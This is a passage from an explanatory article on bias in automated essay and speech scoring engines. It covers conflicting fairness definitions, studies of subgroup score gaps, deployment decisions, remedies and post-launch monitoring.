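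For the third reading question, Johnson and McCaffrey compared groups at equal true scores and multiplied each feature's group difference by its weight in the engine to find how many points it added to the gap. The five character pairs that most favoured Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students included "tw" and "mo". Four of the five came from words in the question, which asked about "two distinct sides" and which was "more persuasive". Asian students repeated the question's wording more often, and the engine gave them higher scores for it. They also used a wider variety of character pairs, 127 on average compared with 82, which added about 0.07 points to the gap.

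A difference between groups on a feature doesn't prove bias. Two groups with equal overall scores may have different strengths, such as better grammar in one and better pronunciation in the other, and a good engine should measure both. Subject experts therefore have to decide whether a flagged feature is part of the construct. For example, repeating the question's wording might be a sign of a focused answer, or it might just be padding.

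Comparing people with the same machine score can also hide bias or attribute it to the wrong feature. Suppose an engine's score is the average of two features, and one of them gives a group an undeserved 0.2 points. Among people with the same machine score, members of that group will be 0.1 points higher on the biased feature and 0.1 points lower on the other, so the unbiased feature will seem biased against them. If both features gave the group an extra 0.2 points, the comparison would reveal neither bias. Comparing people with equal true scores avoids both mistakes.

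For engines built on language models, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* suggests saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of a response raised or lowered its score. These methods can show that a certain phrase affects the score, but someone still has to judge whether it should.

Johnson and McCaffrey also reduced the gap during training, by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the third question's engine. A penalty large enough to remove much of the gap lowered PRMSE from 0.62 to 0.60, and larger penalties lowered it further. The loss was small, but the engine was already too inaccurate, and they concluded that it might be best not to use automated scoring for that question. They also warned that closing a gap between language groups could open one between genders, because the penalty changes the features' weights without regard to what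 the features measure.

### Why an engine cannot satisfy every definition

Researchers in machine learning have defined fairness in many ways, and most definitions of fairness between groups belong to one of three families. Johnson and McCaffrey apply them to test scores:

- **Independence** requires the same distribution of machine scores in every group.
- **Separation** requires the same distribution of machine scores among people with equal true scores.
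- **Sufficiency** requires the same distribution of true scores among people with equal machine scores.

They reject independence for tests because it would hide real differences in skill. Separation and sufficiency both seem reasonable, but an imperfect scoring engine generally cannot satisfy both when groups differ in ability.

Suppose an engine's score is the true score plus random noise, with the same noise distribution for everyone. This engine satisfies separation, but its scores are noisy measures, just as ratings are, so the earlier calculation applies to them. If true scores account for 70 per cent of the variance in machine scores within each group and the groups' averages are one point apart, people from different groups with the same machine score will have true scores that differ by 0.3 points on average. Making equal machine scores correspond to the same average true score in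 both groups would require giving group A extra points for the same answer, which would violate separation.

Pass/fail decisions create the same conflict. Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B truly meet the standard.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Test takers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meet the standard | 600 | 300 |
| Meet the standard and pass | 540 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Fall short but pass | 60 of 400 (15%) | 30 of 700 (4%) |
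| Passes that are deserved | 540 of 600 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |

A pass is equally likely to be deserved in both groups, and people who meet the standard have the same chance of passing. But someone who falls short is more than three times as likely to pass in group A as in group B. Raising the pass rate for people who fall short in group B to 15 per cent would let 105 of them pass, and only 72 per cent of group B's passes would then be deserved. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind this arithmetic in 2017, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out. The identity relates a group's two error rates, the share of its positive results that are correct and the share of the group that qualifies.

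*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities, such as a defendant's estimated chance of committing another crime. It considers three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same real probability in every group, people who have the predicted outcome should get the same average score in every group, and so should people who don't. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in every group, and they can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions is approximately true. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), from which Loukina and colleagues adapted their definitions, reaches the same conclusion for yes-or-no predictions.

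Scores can satisfy all three of Loukina and colleagues' own measures without perfect accuracy or equal distributions of ratings, although they conclude that this may also be impossible. The noisy ratings in their first simulation would have passed all three before the regression adjusted them, because the errors were unrelated to either the rating or the speaker's language. The regression created the average gaps by pulling scores towards the mean, which reduced the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.17. Stretching the scores can therefore remove this kind of gap, but it makes individual scores less accurate and does not remove the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

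### Matching the definition to the use of the score

Separation matters most for an international admissions test, where people with different first languages compete for the same places. Two applicants who speak English equally well should expect the same score. Loukina and colleagues consider it unacceptable to use an engine that fails this requirement in high-stakes international testing, even if its overall accuracy is equal for all groups. They think equal accuracy might be enough when several countries use an engine independently and nobody compares scores across countries.

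Average gaps matter most when people compare group averages or track them over time. If a programme replaced its raters with the simulated engine, German speakers' average score would fall from 3.35 to 3.16, and a reader could mistake this for a decline in their English. The remedy would be to make the engine more accurate, especially at the ends of the scale, or to change its scale. Studying how it handles German accents would not help, since it scores German speakers the same way as everyone else.

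Sufficiency is more relevant to a university that applies one minimum score to all applicants and wants that score to indicate the same level of English in each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar argument for medical scores, which a doctor may compare with a single threshold. For decisions with only two outcomes, it bases the choice of criterion on the harm each error does. Missed cases may matter most if a positive result only leads to a second look, but the false positive rate should be equal across groups if a positive result leads to detention. An AI-text detector's false positive rate is a measure of this second kind, since it covers only texts that people wrote themselves.

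For a high-stakes test, it makes sense for a testing programme to use the gap at equal true scores to judge whether the engine treats groups alike. It also makes sense to publish the average gap, because that is the change in scores each group will experience.

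## What studies of scoring engines have found

Most large studies have found only small average gaps between machine and human scores for the main demographic groups in a school system. Studies have found larger gaps between speakers of different first languages, and the size and direction of these gaps vary by engine. Many of the studies compared group averages, or writers with equal human ratings, so some of the bias they report could come from the pull towards the mean or from chance errors in the ratings.

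### E-rater and GRE essays from China

In 2012, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali of ETS compared e-rater's scores with human ratings by gender, ethnicity and country on the TOEFL and the GRE. The scores were very similar for most groups. The best-known exception is that GRE essays by test takers in China got higher scores from e-rater than from human raters.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater® Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistical analysis and human review of essays to look for the causes of such gaps on the GRE. They considered whether e-rater, the raters or both were at fault. They attributed the gaps to different ways of scoring, because raters seemed to follow conditional rules while e-rater adds up weighted features.

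Some test takers memorise shell text, which is text that would fit almost any topic. If an essay consists mostly of fluent, well-organised shell text, a rater may decide that it cannot get more than 3 because it has no argument about the topic. E-rater's weighted sum has no such ceiling, so high values for grammar and organisation can still raise the essay to 4 or 5. If test takers in one country memorise shell text more often, e-rater will overscore that country's essays on average, though it would also overscore anyone else who prepared in the same way. Adding more Chinese essays to the training set might not help much, because e-rater would still use a weighted sum.

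The gaps did not distort test takers' scores because ETS used e-rater only to check the human rating, with thresholds for how far the two could differ. If an engine had been the only rater, the scores would have included the whole gap.

### Texas results by student group

In Texas, the engine scores most responses alone, and the Texas Education Agency reported results by student group for spring 2024. It compared machine and human scores on the random sample of responses that people also scored. The sample had about 917,000 responses to 24 questions, including 217,000 from English learners, whom Texas calls emergent bilingual students. The table shows each group's SMD, averaged over the eight questions of each type. Positive values mean the engine scored the group higher than people did.

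| Group | One-point short answers | Two-point short answers | Essays: conventions | Essays: ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Black | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Latino | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| White | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Female | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Male | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

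Every figure is well within the stricter limit of 0.10, although the agency applied the looser limit of 0.15. The pull towards the mean should be slight here, because the engine's scores were nearly as spread out as the human scores and, on most questions, agreed with them at least as well as human scorers agreed with each other. One of the eight two-point questions missed the limit for exact agreement among English learners and among boys. The report's table shows this result for English learners, but its text lists them among the groups for which every question passed.

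These results are reassuring, but they have several weaknesses:

- **Averaging over questions can hide gaps.** For all students together, the engine scored conventions 0.10 standard deviations too low in grade 3 and 0.07 too high in grade 7. Errors like these largely cancel in an average. The agency put the results for single questions in an appendix, and a reviewer should start there.
- **Some groups are missing.** The agency did not report on students with disabilities or on Asian students.
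- **The engine had already seen part of the sample.** Its developers had used about a quarter of the short answers and an eighth of the essays to build it, which would make it look slightly more accurate than it is.
- **The automatic zeros are left out,** as they are from the agency's overall figures.

### A language model and eleven first languages

Even when average gaps are this small, groups can differ greatly at particular score levels. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned and tested Gemma 3, a Google language model that anyone can download and run. The training set was 480 rated essays on two topics. The test set was 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other topics, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages.

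ETS has published only a broad band for each of these essays: low (average ratings of 1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model's score fell in the right band for 78 per cent of essays, and its QWK was 0.70. Accuracy varied a great deal with the writer's first language but hardly at all with the topic. The model put 86 per cent of the German speakers' high-band essays in the right band, but only 52 per cent of the Japanese speakers'.

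The model moved about 84 Japanese speakers' essays up from the low band and about 91 down from the high band. These errors nearly cancel, so a comparison of averages would miss much of the error.

Gayed therefore compared the model's scores within each band and measured each language's average difference in units of standard deviation. The table's second column shows the share of essays that human raters put in the high band.

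| First language | Rated high by people | Model's offset within bands |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

Speakers of the four European languages scored higher than speakers of the three East Asian ones in every band, by 0.21 points among essays that people had rated low, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. The mix of languages in the training set does not explain this, because the offsets for Korean and Spanish speakers have opposite signs even though the set included similar numbers of their essays (56 and 52).

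Gayed leaves open whether the model responds to traces of a first language that have no bearing on quality, or whether the essays differ in quality within a band. The table gives some support to the second explanation, because its two columns rank the languages in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.96). A band covers a wide range of quality, and a group with many strong writers will tend to have more essays near the top of each band. Chance errors in the ratings shift the results in the same direction, as they do whenever an evaluator compares people with equal ratings.

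For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that each language's ratings follow a bell curve that fits the published band counts and have a reliability of 0.8. A model that reproduced every true score would still show gaps of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.24 points between the European and East Asian groups in the low, medium and high bands. That is about half of the observed gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. The model may well be biased, but probably by less than the offsets suggest. ETS could settle the question by comparing the model's scores with the original ratings, which are more detailed than the bands.

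An earlier study offers better evidence of a real effect for German speakers. As Gayed reports, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and tested it on 880 of the same TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. It scored all four groups higher than the raters did, with the largest difference for German speakers (an SMD of 0.29). German speakers also had the highest human ratings, so the pull towards the mean should have lowered their scores relative to the others. The model seems to have given more credit than the raters did for something in their writing. However, Liu and colleagues trained and tested the model on essays about the same topics by speakers of the same four languages, so the gap might differ on new topics.

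### The French certification test

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* used a more balanced sample and found effects of language only where raters disagreed. The researchers balanced the 27,683 essays by proficiency level and by the language that candidates mostly used in daily life, which reduces the differences in average level that cause a pull towards the mean. They then trained eight engine designs, all based on a French language model, and calculated the three measures that Loukina and colleagues had proposed.

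The language effects came from 791 essays on which two raters had differed by two levels. The largest effect was an R² of 0.20 for score accuracy. That would normally be substantial, but each test set would have contained only about 79 of these essays, because the researchers trained and tested each design ten times on different parts of the data. If they used the eight language categories from their sampling, chance alone would produce an average R² of about 0.09 in a sample that small, and the highest of many such results could easily be 0.20.

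The researchers also examined 961 essays that had each been rated by 9 to 55 people, and found no bias. These ratings contain much less chance error than a pair of ratings, so comparing essays with equal ratings is more trustworthy. But the set is too small to rule out a problem for speakers of any one less common language.

The researchers read individual essays and found a problem that no comparison of large groups would reveal. One candidate had typed "è" instead of "e" throughout an essay. A French reader could follow it easily, but the engines scored it very inaccurately. The researchers suggest that a keyboard problem or an undiagnosed eye condition may have been the cause. They also found that their best engine seemed to rely heavily on spelling and other word-level errors to identify beginners. It placed some essays with fluent sentences but many misspellings at the lowest level,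 two levels below the human rating. Such an engine could be unfair to writers with dyslexia, whom the study did not examine as a group.

### Adding demographic data to an essay scorer

Human graders are sometimes influenced by a student's background, so an engine might predict graders' scores better if it had the same information. Ch'ng and Chua (2026) tested this in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, using ASAP 2.0, a public collection of about 24,000 American school essays scored from 1 to 6. They trained one version of a small language model on the essays and questions alone, and a second version on the same material with the student's income status, disability status, English-learner status, gender and ethnicity written before each essay.

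The extra information made the engine worse. QWK fell from 0.727 to 0.656, and average scores moved further from the human ones.

| Group | Human average | Engine with essay text only | Engine with demographic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a disability | 2.36 | 2.56 | 2.76 |
| Students without a disability | 3.03 | 3.13 | 3.26 |
| English learners | 2.51 | 2.65 | 2.82 |
| Other students | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.27 |

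Both versions scored every group too high, probably because the training penalised errors on rare scores more heavily and the top score of 6 was very rare.

The first version overscored students with a disability by 0.20 points and other students by 0.10. Ch'ng and Chua attribute this version's errors to the pull towards the mean, which raises the scores of weaker groups. But the same pull should have raised English learners' scores by almost as much, because their average human score was 0.52 points below that of other students, compared with 0.67 points below for students with a disability. The engine overscored English learners by only 0.03 points more than other students, so the extra 0.10 points for students with a disability may have a more specific cause.

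The study's significance tests are a poor guide to which groups the engine scored badly. They flagged students of two or more races in comparisons with Black, white and Hispanic students. But the engine's first version came closest to the human average for students of two or more races, overscoring them by an average of 0.02 points, compared with 0.13 or 0.14 for the other three groups.

Even if demographic data had improved accuracy, using them on a test would be hard to defend because two students could submit the same essay and get different scores. An evaluator can check an engine for this by changing only the demographic label. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check by swapping personal names associated with different ethnic groups in essays. According to Ch'ng and Chua, the swap had no apparent effect on the engines' scores.

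Even without names and labels, an essay can contain features related to the student's background. Kwako and Ormerod (2024) found that the internal representations of XLNet, a language model, weakly predicted the demographic group of an essay's writer. The model also magnified small biases in the human scores.

### The same essays, different engines

In *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage*, Litman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three kinds of engine to score the same set of essays, in which upper-elementary students had to use evidence from a text. One used hand-designed features, one was a neural network that learned its own features, and one combined the two. The engines showed different biases, involving gender, race and family income. Fairness results for one engine therefore do not carry over to its replacement, so a programme that replaces a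 feature-based engine with a more accurate neural one has to repeat its whole subgroup analysis.

Results can vary just as much from one question to another. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) compared a conventional feature-based engine with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that scored essays from a prompt, using more than 25,000 American school essays on 15 questions. The feature-based engine was usually more accurate, with a QWK between 0.39 and 0.79, compared with 0.25 to 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini without example essays.

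The measure of fairness was equalized odds. An engine should give a 4 equally often in each group among essays that people scored 4. It should also give a 4 equally often in each group among essays to which people gave a different score. A value of 0.40 means that one of these rates differs by 40 percentage points between two groups.

On some questions, the gap between English learners and other students was as large as 0.40. The feature-based engine had a much larger gap, 0.75, for essays scored 4 on a question about seeking multiple opinions. GPT-4o-mini's gaps on that question were smaller but still large, at 0.40 for a score of 2 and 0.30 for a score of 3. But GPT-4o-mini had the larger gender gap on several questions.

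On the question about multiple opinions, a model given only the students' demographic data predicted their human scores with a QWK of 0.81, while the feature-based engine, which used the essays themselves, reached only 0.39. On the other 14 questions, demographic data gave a QWK between almost zero and 0.57. The students who answered this question may have come from groups with very different levels of skill, in which case the figures partly reflect the mix of students.

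Plasencia-Calaña gives neither the number of essays behind each gap nor a confidence interval. These omissions matter most for the rare scores at either end of the scale. If only four essays from a group have a 6, one error changes that group's rate by 25 percentage points. The very large gaps for high scores may therefore be based on only a few essays.

### The extra evidence a prompted model needs

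A developer can set up a prompted model without any human ratings, so nothing in the process ensures that the model applies the scoring guide the way trained raters do. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, ETS researchers prompted GPT-4 with the question, the scoring guide and the response, and compared its scores with human ratings and with e-rater's scores.

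| Test | GPT-4 and human rating (QWK) | E-rater and human rating (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis (for teachers) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On GRE and Praxis essays, GPT-4 typically scored one point higher than human raters when they had given a 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower when they had given a 6. This pattern would shift group averages even if GPT-4 scored equally good essays the same across groups, and the sample was too small to show whether it did.

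The paper asks for the same subgroup comparisons as for other engines, plus evidence on several points that matter less for a weighted sum of features:

- **Repeatability.** A regression always gives the same score to the same features. The researchers set GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Llama model (an open-weight model from Meta) to the least random setting, and only Llama's scores were perfectly consistent. A programme should rescore a fixed set of responses over time and check that no group's scores vary more than others.
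- **The prompt.** Small changes in wording can change the scores, so the developer should record the versions tried. The ETS prompt told GPT-4 to give a zero to any answer that would frustrate a high-school English teacher. An instruction like that could easily penalise second-language writers for something outside the scoring guide.
- **The model's reasons.** Experts should compare the reasons a model gives with the scoring guide. In this trial they judged the reasons accurate for 65 per cent of the responses they reviewed. Even an accurate reason may not be what produced the score.
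- **The original training text.** The developer should report what is known about the data behind the model and any published results on its fairness.

The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify using GPT-4 to score these tests unless a programme combined its scores with e-rater's, human ratings or both. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may agree with raters much better, but programmes would still need these checks because a company can change or withdraw a model they depend on.

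### Which gaps recur

First language and English-learner status come up in these studies more often than any other characteristic, but the direction of the scoring difference varies. E-rater scored essays from China higher than human raters did, while Gemma 3 gave Chinese speakers lower scores than others in the same band. Relative to human ratings, GPT-4o marked Asian American students down more than other groups. An evaluator cannot assume that engines in general favour or penalise East Asian writers, and a correction for one engine could make another worse.

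For English learners in American schools, average gaps are mostly small. They were at most 0.04 standard deviations in Texas and not substantive in the NAEP mathematics competition. The problems in the NAEP reading competition and in Plasencia-Calaña's data appeared on particular questions, which is a good reason to examine results by question before averaging them. Gender gaps also tend to be small in these studies, though Litman and colleagues found some. Disability has received less attention. Ch'ng and Chua found that their text-only engine's largest gap was for students with a disability, but Texas did not report on these students.

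Johnson and McCaffrey recommend comparing writers with equal true scores, but none of these studies did. Each study's method leaves at least one other explanation for a gap.

| Study | What it compared | What else could produce a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Education Agency | Average scores | Pull towards the mean, probably slight |
| Ch'ng and Chua | Average scores and distributions of errors | Pull towards the mean |
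| Gayed | Scores within a broad band | Differences in quality within the band, rating error |
| Plasencia-Calaña | Error rates at the same human rating | Rating error, very few essays |
| *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* | Errors overall and at the same human rating | Rating error, chance in small samples |

The direction of a gap can help separate these explanations. The pull towards the mean lowers strong groups' scores, so it cannot explain why GPT-3.5 scored German speakers most leniently. Rating error favours strong groups when an evaluator compares writers with equal ratings, so it could explain part of Gayed's offsets.

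## Deciding whether to deploy, and checking afterwards

After an evaluation, someone has to decide whether the engine may score real tests. McCaffrey and colleagues describe limits as "checkpoints" that inform a wider judgement, rather than as rules for making "go/no-go" decisions. That judgement also depends on the stakes of the test, the weight of each question in the total score, any other evidence about what the engine measures, and whether the programme could manage without the engine. A programme may apply a limit strictly or treat it as one warning among several, but it should record which it does.

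People can use judgement to excuse any result. As its main protection against this, the guide recommends that the contractor and client agree on the limits before the evaluation, but someone can still explain away a result that exceeds those limits. A programme can also list in advance the reasons it will accept for exceeding a limit, and set a second, wider limit beyond which it will accept no explanation.

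### ETS's two case studies

The guide illustrates its advice with two invented testing programmes. The first is an admissions test for professional schools that is considering an upgrade to its essay engine. The new version has a PRMSE of 0.76, just above the guide's suggested minimum of 0.75, while the version in use has 0.66. If the new version had narrowly missed the minimum, rejecting it would have left a worse engine in place, so the decision should also depend on the alternative. The new version's subgroup SMDs run from about 0 to 0.10. The guide does not give the old engine's SMDs, so readers cannot check whether the upgrade makes any group's scores worse while improving accuracy overall.

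The second programme is a social studies test for schools. The engine alone scores five short written answers, which make up about 40 per cent of the total, and teachers receive the results as feedback. All but two of the subgroup SMDs are below 0.10, and both exceptions come from the comparison of racial and ethnic groups.

One of these was 0.12. The programme accepted it because the group was small and a review of the question found no substantive fairness problem. The other was 0.145, on question 1, which the programme left out of reported scores. Reviewers thought the question's wording might be troublesome, the group's sample was large, and the effect on reported scores was substantial for many of the group's members. The engine also scored this question badly for everyone, with a PRMSE of 0.28. The human raters were probably not the cause, because two of them agreed well (a QWK of 0.85).

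If the sizes of the two groups were swapped, the decision on question 1 would stand, because doubtful wording and poor accuracy are reasons to withhold a question however few students are in the group. The other decision would be hard to defend, because with a large sample, 0.12 would be a fairly precise estimate of a gap beyond the usual limit. The only evidence in the engine's favour would be the review of the question, which can identify bad wording but cannot show that the engine scores the answers fairly.

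The programme's appeal to size confuses a small sample with a small group. A small sample makes the estimate uncertain, which is a reason to collect more data. With 60 responses and a correlation of 0.75, the interval around 0.12 runs from −0.06 to 0.30. A small group means that fewer students are affected, but each of them loses as much as they would in a larger group.

A better argument for the programme would have been that one short answer contributes little to the total score. If scores on the question have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and total scores have one of 4.5, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations on the question moves the group's average total by only about 0.02 standard deviations. This argument holds for a group of any size, but it would fail for a test that consists of a single essay.

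The guide does not give the direction of the scoring error for either group. On question 1, the engine scored test takers as a whole 0.148 standard deviations too low. If it also scored the group 0.145 too low, it treated the group much like everyone else, but if it scored the group 0.145 too high, the group gained about 0.29 relative to the average test taker.

The same case study shows how easily a limit can be relaxed. The programme required a squared correlation of at least 0.80 between machine scores and true scores, and set aside any question below that for further analysis. Only question 5 passed, with 0.83. Questions 2 and 3 reached 0.67, yet the guide's summary of the evaluation reports no major concerns about them.

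### Remedies and what they cost

The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. Retraining on a better sample is appropriate when the original training set had few responses from the group. It will not help much if the engine cannot measure something that raters reward, and it will preserve a bias that came from the raters. The programme also has to pay for more human ratings, and for a new evaluation sample if it used the old one to guide the repair.

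Dropping a feature makes sense when the feature accounts for the gap and experts agree that it is not part of the construct. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, as in the speech-scoring study by Loukina and colleagues.

Rescaling takes almost no effort, but it applies the same change to everyone. If an engine scores one group 0.12 standard deviations too low and all other students 0.10 too low, adding 0.10 to every score leaves the group only 0.02 too low. If the other students' scores were already right, adding 0.10 would make them too high by that amount and leave the gap between the groups unchanged.

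Averaging each machine score with a human rating halves the engine's contribution to a gap between groups, but the programme then has to pay for a human rating of every response. In ETS's admissions example, if the two scores differ by more than one point, the programme gets a second human rating and averages all three. This rule catches large errors on single essays but does little about a steady bias of 0.12 standard deviations, which seldom produces a difference that large. Alternatively, the programme can use the human rating as the score and the engine only to check it, which keeps the engine's bias out of most final scores.

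Sending only some responses to people is cheaper. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) proposes, as one option for national exams, that the machine screen essays first so that human assessors can concentrate on borderline cases and disagreements. The Texas Education Agency sends people the responses its engine scores with the least confidence, and people scored 28 per cent of all responses in spring 2024. If people scored that share of a group's responses and the engine had a gap of 0.12 on the rest, the gap in the final scores would be about 0.09. The benefit could be smaller if the engine gives wrong scores with high confidence, so the programme should measure the gap among the responses it does not send to people.

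Withdrawing a question removes its gap, but it shortens the test and may leave out part of what the test is meant to measure. Without question 1, the written share of ETS's social studies test would fall from 40 per cent to about a third. Paying people to score the answers avoids that loss, if the question itself is sound.

### Why programmes avoid separate rules for each group

A more direct remedy is to give each group its own scoring model, or to add points to the scores of a group that the engine scores too low. Testing programmes generally avoid both, because two students could then submit the same answer and get different scores. In American employment testing, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban does not cover school tests, but it shows that there is little tolerance for the practice.

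Such adjustments are also inaccurate. Suppose an engine scores a group 0.12 standard deviations too low on average because 30 per cent of its members dictate their answers and lose 0.40 each. Adding 0.12 to every member's score would leave the students who dictate 0.28 short and give the other 70 per cent points they had not earned. The programme would also need to have each student's group on record at the time of scoring, and a rule for students who belong to several groups.

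McCaffrey and colleagues see a use for separate models as a diagnostic exercise, though the programme would still score everyone with a single model. If a model trained only on English learners' responses weights spelling very differently from one trained on everyone else's, the developer knows where to look for a problem.

Sending all dictated answers to human raters is easier to justify, because the choice depends on how the student produced the answer, and the raters use the same scoring guide as for any other answer.

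### The written record

Someone who was not involved should be able to follow the decision from the record and repeat the analysis. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, say that an evaluation should take into account the purpose of the automated scoring, the design of the test and the quality of the human scores, so the record should begin with those. Drawing mainly on McCaffrey and colleagues' guide, it should also contain:

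- the version of the engine, and for a prompted language model the exact prompt and settings
- the groups considered, the reasons for choosing them and the smallest sample accepted
- the dates, sizes and make-up of the training and evaluation samples, with archived copies of both
- the formula for each statistic, the limits, the date on which the parties agreed them, and whether they are strict
- the rules for automatic zeros, for sending responses to people and for combining scores
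- the results for every planned group, including the inconclusive ones
- the decision, the reasons for it and the person responsible, including any part that cost played
- the uses for which the engine is not suitable, and the plan for monitoring it

The table shows how the central page might look for one essay question with a limit of ±0.10. The figures are invented. A negative SMD means the engine scored the group lower than raters did. The intervals assume that machine and human scores have a correlation of 0.75 and equal spread.

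| Group | Responses | SMD | 95 per cent interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test takers | 4,000 | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | Use the engine, with the exceptions below |
| English learners, first language Spanish | 800 | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | Within the limit |
| Former English learners | 770 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | Within the limit |
| English learners, first language Vietnamese | 60 | −0.12 | −0.30 to 0.06 | Inconclusive; rate 340 more responses before reporting scores |
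| Students who dictated answers | 400 | −0.21 | −0.28 to −0.14 | Outside the limit; human raters score all dictated answers |

The Vietnamese speakers' SMD is the same size as the one ETS's hypothetical programme accepted, but here the small sample leads to more data collection rather than approval.

### Monitoring after launch

An engine can pass its evaluation and start to fail later, so people need to keep rating a sample of responses. McCaffrey and colleagues advise this whenever an engine is the only scorer. In their own social studies example, however, the programme collected human ratings only in the trial before launch, so it would have no ratings with which to detect a gap that appeared later.

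Texas monitors its engine and its raters on each question every day. Even a random sample of 10 per cent, like Texas's, can include too few responses from small groups. On a test with 75,000 test takers, a group making up 2 per cent of them would contribute about 150 responses to the sample, which gives a margin of about 0.11 on the SMD. Rating a larger share of that group's responses would narrow the margin.

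Massachusetts also has people rate 10 per cent of essays in grades 3 to 8, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the state's education department. In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score. In 2025 a technical fault led to wrong scores on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and the department learned of it because a teacher in Lowell compared students' essays with their scores. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that one essay had received 0 out of 7, and that a district official who reread it gave it a 6. The contractor then rescored the affected essays.

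If the 10 per cent sample was random, it should have included around 140 of the affected essays, although the official suggested that a check of that size might not be enough. Errors on 0.2 per cent of essays barely change an average, even when each error is large, so a programme that monitored only averages and agreement rates could easily miss them. Programmes should also have someone read every response on which the engine and the rater differ by several points, and check whether they come disproportionately from one group.

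Complaints are useful evidence of scoring errors, but some schools are more likely to make them than others. Menchaca reports that Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the rise in rescoring requests to greater awareness, as superintendents told one another about the process. A group whose schools rarely ask for reviews could have as many errors as other groups but far fewer corrections. Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final, so every district at least has the same opportunity to do so.

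The monitoring plan should specify which results trigger a review and which ones stop the engine from scoring alone. If a programme checks ten groups every month and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will get about six false alarms a year. Waiting for two alarms in a row for the same group, in the same direction, would cut false alarms to roughly one every seven years, but a real problem would affect at least one more month of scores. For a very large gap, the programme should act on the first alarm.

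Raters can become harsher or more lenient over time, so an alarm does not always mean that the engine is at fault. To check, the programme can have current raters rescore some old responses without seeing the earlier ratings. If the new ratings are lower and the engine's scores for the same responses are unchanged, the raters have become harsher.

### When earlier evidence expires

The Center for Assessment warns that machine scores become less accurate when the distribution of test takers' scores changes, and that an engine trained on one question often works poorly on another without new training and checks. A state that starts testing many newly arrived students should therefore repeat its subgroup analysis, even if it keeps the same engine. Each new question also needs its own analysis, because several of the largest gaps in earlier studies appeared on single questions. A leaked question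 can make scores less accurate because students may memorise answers unlike any in the training set.

Retraining produces a new engine, so the relevant subgroup results are those for the retrained version. Texas, for example, rescores all the responses when it retrains its engine during the testing period, but keeps any human scores.

With a prompted language model, the vendor may make the change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of several models on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Harshness shifted in all five comparisons, as the researchers had expected. Agreement with human raters clearly changed in four, although they had expected it to stay about the same. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5, agreement, measured by QWK, rose by 0.025 to 0.059. With version 4.6 it fell by 0.090 to 0.128. A newer model may therefore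 be a worse scorer, even if the previous update was an improvement.

Evidence may not transfer between institutions either. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model* (2026) reports that agreement on university coursework depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. A vendor's results from another client can therefore justify running a trial, but they cannot replace one.

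A programme can see how an update affects each group by scoring the same fixed set of responses with the old and new versions. This works even for small groups, because the comparison involves no rater error. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.95 and are equally spread out, 60 responses give a margin of about 0.08 on the change in a group's average, compared with 0.18 for the SMD against a single human rating. The comparison shows only that the scores have changed, so the programme still needs human ratings of the set to tell whether the new version is fairer.

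The programme can run this check before switching only if the old version remains available. It should therefore ask the vendor for a fixed version, notice of any change and a period in which both versions run. An open-weight model avoids the problem, because the programme can keep its own copy and decide when to update.

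## How detector errors differ between groups of writers

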